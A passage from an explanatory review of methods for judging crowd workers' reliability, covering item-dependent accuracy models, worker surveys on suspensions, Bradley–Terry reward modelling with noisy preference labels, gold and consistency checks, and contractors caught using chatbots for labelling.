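The method also suits volunteers better than paid workers. About two thirds of the answers in the main search were unnecessary, because the software analysed them only once a day and people kept classifying images that were ready for retirement. The project paid no wages for these answers, but a requester who pays for every label would pay for them, and for labels from people whose weight is close to zero. Removing a persistent guesser therefore still makes sense in paid work.

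### Accuracy that varies with the item

Space Warps gave each volunteer one pair of probabilities for all images. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes Theodon, a model that Meta had put into production, which lets a worker's accuracy vary from item to item. Meta used it to estimate how much of the content on its platforms broke the rules. An automatic classifier first scores each item between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break them, and people then label a sample, usually with no more than three labels per item.

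Theodon draws two curves for each worker, which show the probabilities of recognising a violation and of recognising acceptable content at each classifier score. A worker may be nearly perfect on posts that look harmless and much less reliable on borderline ones.

Estimating a whole curve from a few labels requires an assumption about its shape. Theodon uses a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth curves in which accuracies at nearby scores are correlated. With a typical setting, the correlation is 0.61 between scores 0.1 apart and 0.01 between scores 0.3 apart, on the scale the model uses before converting to probabilities. Both curves have a prior mean of 0.8. In parts of the range where a worker has many labels, the curve follows the data, and where there are few, it shrinks towards 0.8 and its interval widens.

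Even a long record can have gaps. In a public collection of labelled film-review sentences, the worker with the most labels had almost none in some parts of the score range. Separate accuracy estimates for those parts were impossible or extremely uncertain, but Theodon could still use information from neighbouring scores.

On the film reviews, most of the improvement in the labels came from using the classifier's score, and little came from letting workers' accuracy vary. With three labels per sentence, a model with one accuracy table per worker and no classifier score reached 0.928 on a measure of how well it ranked positive sentences above negative ones, where 1 is perfect. Using the score to estimate how likely each sentence was to be positive raised this to 0.960, and letting workers' accuracy vary as well raised it to 0.965. The curves are more useful for judging and training workers,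 and Meta used them partly for this. Nguyen and colleagues do not describe any rule for removing workers.

### What workers say about evaluation

Workers often don't know which rules apply to them. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Asked whether their employer clearly stated the standards for remaining in good standing, 14% said the standards were completely clear, 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear.

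The survey found that 31% of respondents had been suspended at some point, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. The text also describes the 31% as nearly a quarter, so the exact figure is in doubt. One worker for Outlier, a platform that supplies AI training data, lost access for three months over an alleged breach of community guidelines. The worker emailed support, got what looked like an automatic reply, and regained access only because a manager stepped in. Krista Pawloski, who worked on Mechanical Turk, said the platform never explained suspensions and justified this as a way to stop scammers.

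A requester can tell workers what accuracy they need and which answers they got wrong without revealing which of the next tasks are gold. Appen's rules for visible gold tasks do this, and they also give workers a way to object. There is still some reason to keep the detection method secret, since a guesser who knows exactly how a system detects guessing can try to avoid detection.

Some standards also seem too strict for the evidence behind them. A worker in Texas for GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies labellers to Google, said that raters received almost no training and were expected to be 97% accurate. If an employer checks 20 answers, one mistake lowers the score to 95%, and a worker whose true accuracy is 97% has a 46% chance of making at least one. The interviews don't include how many answers GlobalLogic checks.

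The percentages describe the people who answered and may not hold for US data workers in general. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks, after a trial run with union members. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and people who had lost their jobs and left the field may have been harder to reach. The respondents worked for 28 companies, so the figures can't show how any one company's rules perform.

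They also do not show how often platforms remove capable workers by mistake. Some of the suspended workers may have done poor work, and others lost access for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Appen's documentation states when a worker fails but not how many fail or how good they were. Even a count of workers who regained access after a correction would cover only mistakes caused by wrong answer keys.

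A system that removes nobody could provide better evidence. Space Warps let volunteers continue after they missed their first few training images, and it recorded how they did afterwards. Researchers could apply a pass mark to those early answers and count how many volunteers below it turned out to be good. The count would cover only volunteers who stayed long enough, and feedback would have improved some of them, but it would measure how people do after an unlucky start.

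## Experiments with preference labels for training AI models

When workers sort photos or emails, the requester wants the right label for each item, but developers usually collect preference labels to train a model that can score responses nobody has compared. One mistaken label can therefore distort the scores of many other responses. It is also less clear what counts as a mistake, because two careful people may prefer different responses.

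### From labels to rewards

Many developers first train a reward model, which gives each response a number called its reward, and then train the chat model to produce responses with high rewards. The usual link between rewards and labels is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If d is the reward of response A minus the reward of response B, the probability that a person prefers A is

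s(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where s is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. The formula has the same shape as the Rasch model, with a rival response in place of a task's difficulty.

For each label, training computes d, the reward of the response the worker chose minus the reward of the other response, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss −ln s(d), where s is the logistic function. The strength of the adjustment is 1 − s(d), which is close to zero if the model already gave the chosen response a much higher reward and close to one if it gave the other response a much higher reward. A careless wrong answer to an easy comparison therefore affects the model more strongly than almost any other label.

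### Adding the worker's errors

The Bradley–Terry formula treats every label as an honest report. Suppose instead that a worker reports the preference correctly with probability p and reverses it with probability 1 − p. The probability of the label is then

p × s(d) + (1 − p) × s(−d)

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes this formula to Crowd-BT, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2013. For a single label, as for a single vote, the requester needs only the posterior mean of p.

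A worker with p = 0.8 picks the response with the higher reward 79% of the time when the reward gap d is 4, but only 64% of the time when d is 1, because even honest people disagree about close pairs. The score can therefore estimate p only if the gold comparisons are clear-cut.

A simpler approach is to multiply the loss on each worker's labels by that worker's reliability score. The table shows how strongly one label from a worker with p = 0.8 pushes the reward difference towards the worker's choice.

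| What the reward model currently predicts | Label fully trusted | Loss multiplied by 0.8 | Worker error in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response better by 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Both equal | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Other response better by 2 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Other response better by 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the loss reduces every label's effect by a fifth. The worker-error formula barely reduces the effect of a label that fits what the model has learned from the other workers, but it removes almost all the effect of one that strongly contradicts this, since the worker has probably made a mistake. This is a drawback early in training, when a correct label has little effect on a reward model that is confidently wrong.

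The two approaches also lead to different rewards. If 100 workers with p = 0.8 compare the same pair and 74 choose A, multiplying all their losses by 0.8 leaves the best fit at s(d) = 0.74, a reward difference of 1.05. The worker-error formula gives s(d) = 0.90 and a difference of 2.20, because it corrects for errors that pulled the vote towards an even split. A guesser, with p = 0.5, has no influence under the formula, but multiplying the loss by 0.5 still lets their random labels affect the reward at half weight.

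### Two gold comparisons per worker

A developer needs an estimate of p to use either approach. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested gold comparisons on 90 Prolific workers in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. Each worker saw nine prompts, most of which asked for help with something harmful or illegal, and chose the safer of two responses to each. Two of the comparisons were gold. Workers who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment, as stated in the task description.

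The researchers used a reward model to choose the two comparisons with the most certain answers as the gold comparisons. For 45 workers, these looked like the rest of the comparisons. The other 45 workers saw the same two with an added sentence that identified the question as an attention check and told them which response to select. The remaining seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could score them too.

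| Gold comparisons | Accuracy on the other seven, both gold right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one gold wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Even the workers who failed chose the safer response about four times out of five. With log-odds weights, someone who is right 81.1% of the time counts for about 60% as much as someone who is right 92.2% of the time, so discarding everyone who failed would lose a lot of useful labels. The gap between workers who passed and those who failed is about as large as the theory predicts. In the Beta(8, 2) pool, workers who pass a two-question test have an average ability of 0.83, and those who fail average 0.74.

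Two questions provide much less evidence about any one person. Someone who clicks at random has a 25% chance of getting both right, and someone who is right 92% of the time has a 15% chance of missing at least one. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred gold comparisons, partly because workers can exploit a small set.

They conclude that ordinary-looking gold distinguishes good workers better than instructions do. That is plausible, but the experiment is too small to show it. The two gaps differ by 4 points, and luck on seven questions would give that difference a standard error of about 5 points even if about half of each group had failed, which is close to the most precise case. The experiment also can't show that gold or the bonus made people work harder, since every worker had both.

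The instructions were also flawed. One prompt asked how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, and in the published version the added sentence told workers to select the harmful response. A worker who compared the two responses carefully but skipped that sentence would fail.

Paying a bonus also undermines the assumption that a worker's ability is fixed. If ability stays fixed above the pass mark, the chance of failing by bad luck falls exponentially as the number of gold tasks n grows. But a worker who wants the bonus can put in less effort once a longer test makes passing likely enough. To keep the worker's effort at a given level, the requester has to set the pass mark close to that level, so luck still affects the result. Liu and colleagues proved that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n ln n). Going from 10 gold tasks to 100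 divides the variance by about 4.5.

### Learning reliability from the comparisons themselves

Shejole and colleagues estimate workers' reliability and the rewards together, without gold-standard tasks. Their model, BoRaEM, gives each worker a number β between −1 and 1 and sets the probability of a label to s(βd). A worker with β = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry formula, one with β = 0 guesses, and one with β = −1 reverses every preference. Crowd-BT describes a different kind of unreliable worker.

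| Reward difference | Fully reliable worker | Crowd-BT worker, p = 0.8 | BoRaEM worker, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 88% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 80% | 98% |

Each percentage is the chance that a worker chooses the response with the higher reward. The Crowd-BT worker is careless and makes mistakes even on obvious comparisons, while the BoRaEM worker judges quality imprecisely but gets obvious comparisons right. Clear-cut gold comparisons work well for detecting the careless worker but would hardly distinguish the BoRaEM worker from a perfect one. A requester whose workers are attentive but unskilled therefore needs some closer comparisons with trustworthy answers.

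Like the Dawid–Skene model, BoRaEM uses expectation-maximisation and has the mirror-image problem. It therefore starts all workers at β = 0.8, which assumes most are honest.

The researchers tested BoRaEM on two datasets whose true order is known. In the first, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. Plain Bradley–Terry ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly and BoRaEM 79.2%. There was little room for improvement because the dataset's creators had already removed spammers using gold comparisons with large age gaps. In the second, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. Plain Bradley–Terry ordered 68.0% of pairs correctly, BoRaEM 69.6% and Crowd-BT 70.0%.

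The benefit was much larger when the researchers added artificial spammers to the face comparisons, some of whom guessed, some always chose the same side, and some reversed their answers. As spammers rose to 44% of all workers, the plain formula became much less accurate, while BoRaEM stayed among the best methods. Estimating reliability is therefore mostly useful when the pool contains many unreliable workers. Neither collection contains AI responses, so the results don't show how much a chat model would improve.

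Estimating workers' reliability helps less when each worker has made few comparisons. In simulations with 500 workers and as few as four comparisons each, BoRaEM and Crowd-BT ranked items less accurately than plain Bradley–Terry if no workers reversed their answers, because they had to estimate an extra quantity for every worker from too little data. When reliabilities were spread evenly from −1 to 1, plain Bradley–Terry did badly however many comparisons there were, because honest and reversed answers largely cancelled out.

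### From inferred preferences to a chat model

Huang and colleagues did train chat models. Their method, RGPO, first fits the three-by-three tables described at the start, for "A is better", "tie" and "B is better", and infers the most probable preference for each pair. It drops the pairs it infers to be ties and trains the chat model on the rest, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a similar method. DPO needs no separate reward model because it calculates a response's reward from how much more probable the chat model makes it now than before training. It then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between the two responses' rewards.

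RGPO multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on how strongly the workers agreed, with more reliable workers counting for more. With the standard setting, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a two-to-one split among equally reliable workers gets 0.54, and an even split gets 0.50. Because the weight measures agreement rather than reliability itself, a pair on which only one worker expressed a preference gets 0.88 however unreliable that worker is.

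The researchers trained two base models with three methods on two collections of preference labels. They scored each resulting model in three ways, mostly by how often its responses beat those of an older GPT-4 model. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, though many of the gains were small. The largest gains came with SimPO, a method related to DPO that sometimes did worse on noisy labels than no training.

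RGPO's parts were also tested separately on one base model trained with DPO. On a benchmark that corrects for response length, the win rate was 35.6% with ordinary DPO and 38.3% with full RGPO. Inferring the preferences without weighting the loss gave 37.5%, and weighting the loss without inferring the preferences gave 35.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from cleaner labels, and weighting the loss added little.

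It is less certain that the gain came from knowing which annotators were reliable. RGPO classed 29% of the pairs in one collection as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so it also trained on fewer contested pairs. The other collection, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its workers, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for a person, and RGPO still helped. Positions may carry some information about people, but the result suggests that part of the gain came from discounting contested pairs.

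### What these methods assume about a newcomer

The three 2026 models differ greatly in how they treat workers with few labels. Huang and colleagues use no prior. By their formulas, a worker with a single label gets a reliability of 1/3, whether the label was right or wrong, because every row of the worker's table puts all its probability on the one answer the worker gave, and reliability is the average of the three entries for correct answers. This helps explain the cluster of very low scores among people who had labelled little. A worker who never answers "tie" also cannot score above 2/3, however good they are.

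BoRaEM's prior is centred on 0, which amounts to assuming that a new worker is guessing, so it shrinks estimates towards 0 rather than the pool average. Suppose a worker's only label compares two items whose rewards differ by 1. The formula gives β = 0.40 if the label agrees with the current rewards and β = −0.40 if it disagrees. After a single disagreement, the method therefore counts the worker's label as evidence for the opposite preference, the same mistake that occurred with worker C's vote under the uniform prior.

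E³mo-Bench, the collection of video comparisons described earlier, takes a more trusting view. Gao and colleagues put their Beta(10, 2) prior on η, the chance that a worker is not just guessing among "higher", "similar" and "lower". If the model gives an answer probability q for an attentive worker, its probability for this worker is

η × q + (1 − η)/3

Since the method uses the most probable value of η and not the mean, a worker with no comparisons gets 0.90.

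| Method | Scale | No labels yet | After one label that contradicts the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0 to 1 | no estimate | 0.33 |
| BoRaEM | −1 to 1 | 0 | −0.40 |
| E³mo-Bench | 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The last figure assumes that an attentive worker would almost never give that answer and that the prior is given full weight. For a pool of screened workers, the E³mo-Bench prior is the most sensible of the three, because one odd answer changes the estimate only a little. For a pool full of guessers, its estimates would be too high.

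*Users as Annotators* covers a setting where gold comparisons are impossible, because people compare two responses to their own questions. Its method takes one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. It requires only the share of pairs on which an attentive person would prefer the stronger model, not the right answer for any single pair. If that share is 74%, Wald's test with 5% error limits takes more than 20 labels on average to distinguish an attentive user from a guesser, who chooses the stronger model 50% of the time. The experiments gave most simulated users 50 labels each. With a gap of that size between the models, keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version from 60% to 64%. When both responses came from the same model, filtering didn't help.

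### Whether preferences have right answers

All these methods assume that each task has a correct answer. Liu and colleagues accept that people's preferences differ, and choose gold comparisons where the difference should be small. They tested their selection method on six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the 10% of pairs it was most confident about. That is good, but some gold answers could still be wrong, and the reward model's confidence doesn't guarantee that people agree. If earlier annotators shared a bias, the model may also be confident in answers that reflect it.

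Other researchers object to treating disagreement as error. Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *QuMAB*, argue that there is often no single correct judgement of an emotion or a city street, and that a model should learn how each person judges. To cope with workers who have labelled few items, their model bases its description of each worker partly on similarities with other workers. They still screened out careless workers, dropping two of the 15 people they had hired to label emotions.

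Gold-standard tasks can make careful workers with a minority preference look unreliable. Suppose 70% of workers prefer responses that add a safety warning, 30% prefer responses without one, and everyone follows their own preference 90% of the time. On comparisons that don't involve warnings, both groups are right 90% of the time. Suppose also that the answer key follows the majority preference on warnings. If one question in a five-question quiz is about warnings, 92% of the majority get at least four right, but only 69% of the minority do. If half of all gold comparisons are about warnings, a careful minority worker scores 50% on average, the same as someone who guesses.

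Removing the minority also changes what the reward model learns. With everyone included, 66% of labels favour the warning, which gives a reward difference of 0.66. Removing the minority raises these figures to 90% and 2.20. Models that allow negative reliability can also reverse a minority worker's votes. If the worker mostly labels comparisons about warnings, BoRaEM may estimate a negative β and count their votes against warnings as votes in favour.

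These problems come from using gold comparisons with disputed answers and from scoring people by agreement. Clear-cut gold comparisons avoid most of them, provided people on both sides agree on the answers. A requester can check this by looking at how different groups of workers answer each gold comparison before using it to remove anyone.

But workers may also disagree for reasons other than values or carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many workers have no settled preference and make one up when asked. They also point out that workers may understand a word such as "helpful" differently, so one rewards information and another rewards emotional support. A developer who treats such answers as differences in values would build a model around opinions the workers don't hold.

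A Bradley–Terry probability of 73% could mean either that 73% of people always prefer A or that every person prefers A on 73% of occasions. One label from each worker isn't enough to tell which is true. If each worker labels the same pair twice, the two answers will always match in the first case but only 61% of the time in the second.

### Asking the same question twice

Having the same worker repeat a comparison measures quality without an answer key. In the example about warnings, minority and majority workers would each agree with themselves 82% of the time, and guessers 50% of the time, so the check doesn't penalise unusual views.

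Checking whether workers repeat their answers provides weaker evidence of ability than gold tasks do. A worker who is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gives the same answer twice on 68% of yes-or-no comparisons. With 5% error limits, telling such a worker from a guesser takes roughly 14 gold tasks or 40 repeated pairs. The requester also has to swap the order of the responses when repeating a pair, or someone who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent. Workers who remember their first answer will also look more consistent than they are.

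Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently people rated similar items in two existing datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, where people rated responses from chat models, 20% of ratings differed by at least 15 points when the same person rated near-identical exchanges. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a prompt was. For three pairs of differently worded prompts with the same meaning, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

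Most repeated ratings were therefore fairly stable, but the unstable ones were too common to blame on a few bad workers. Age, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks, and because it depended on the wording and content of the prompt.

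Screening the PluriHarms workers by consistency would also have changed the results. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent workers reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. The scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings, since somebody who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

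A worker who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, and so will one who misreads the instructions the same way throughout. Gold comparisons can catch the misreading. A requester can learn more from using a few of both checks than from using either alone. A worker who fails both is probably guessing. One who is consistent but fails the gold comparisons either misunderstands the task or disagrees with the answer key, and talking to the worker would settle which.

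### Workers who use AI

Gold, agreement and consistency checks all assume that the answers come from the worker. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI to do their work. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

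The report doesn't state whether gold tasks were used in these cases, but they would probably have been poor at detecting chatbot use. If a requester selects gold comparisons because a reward model predicts the answer with near certainty, those are also the comparisons a good chatbot is most likely to get right. A worker who pastes every comparison into a chatbot could get a perfect record, and with it the highest weight in the pool, but the score would measure the chatbot's ability. If the worker uses the chatbot only for the entry quiz, the score provides no information about the labels that follow.

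Agreement-based methods may do even worse, because workers who use the same chatbot share its mistakes and so look reliable. A chatbot that gives the same answer each time will also pass a consistency check. Developers who want human judgement to correct a model's faults would then be training it on a similar model's preferences.

The reviewers who check OpenAI contractors' work look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Their instructions require them to judge the overall pattern and forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. Reviewers also may not tell contractors why they suspect them, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This rule also makes it harder for contractors who just work fast or write in that style to contest a dismissal. Many of these signs appear only in written answers. A preference label is a single click,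 so reviewers can examine little besides its timing.

Gold-standard tasks remain useful against open sabotage. Another contractor told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If they did each half the time, they would get a clear-cut comparison right 25% of the time and pass a two-question test 6% of the time.

To detect chatbots, a requester could include comparisons that experts agree on but popular chatbots get wrong, like the gold videos with misleading file data. Such comparisons are hard to find, their answers are more likely than most to be disputed, and they stop being useful once newer chatbots get them right.
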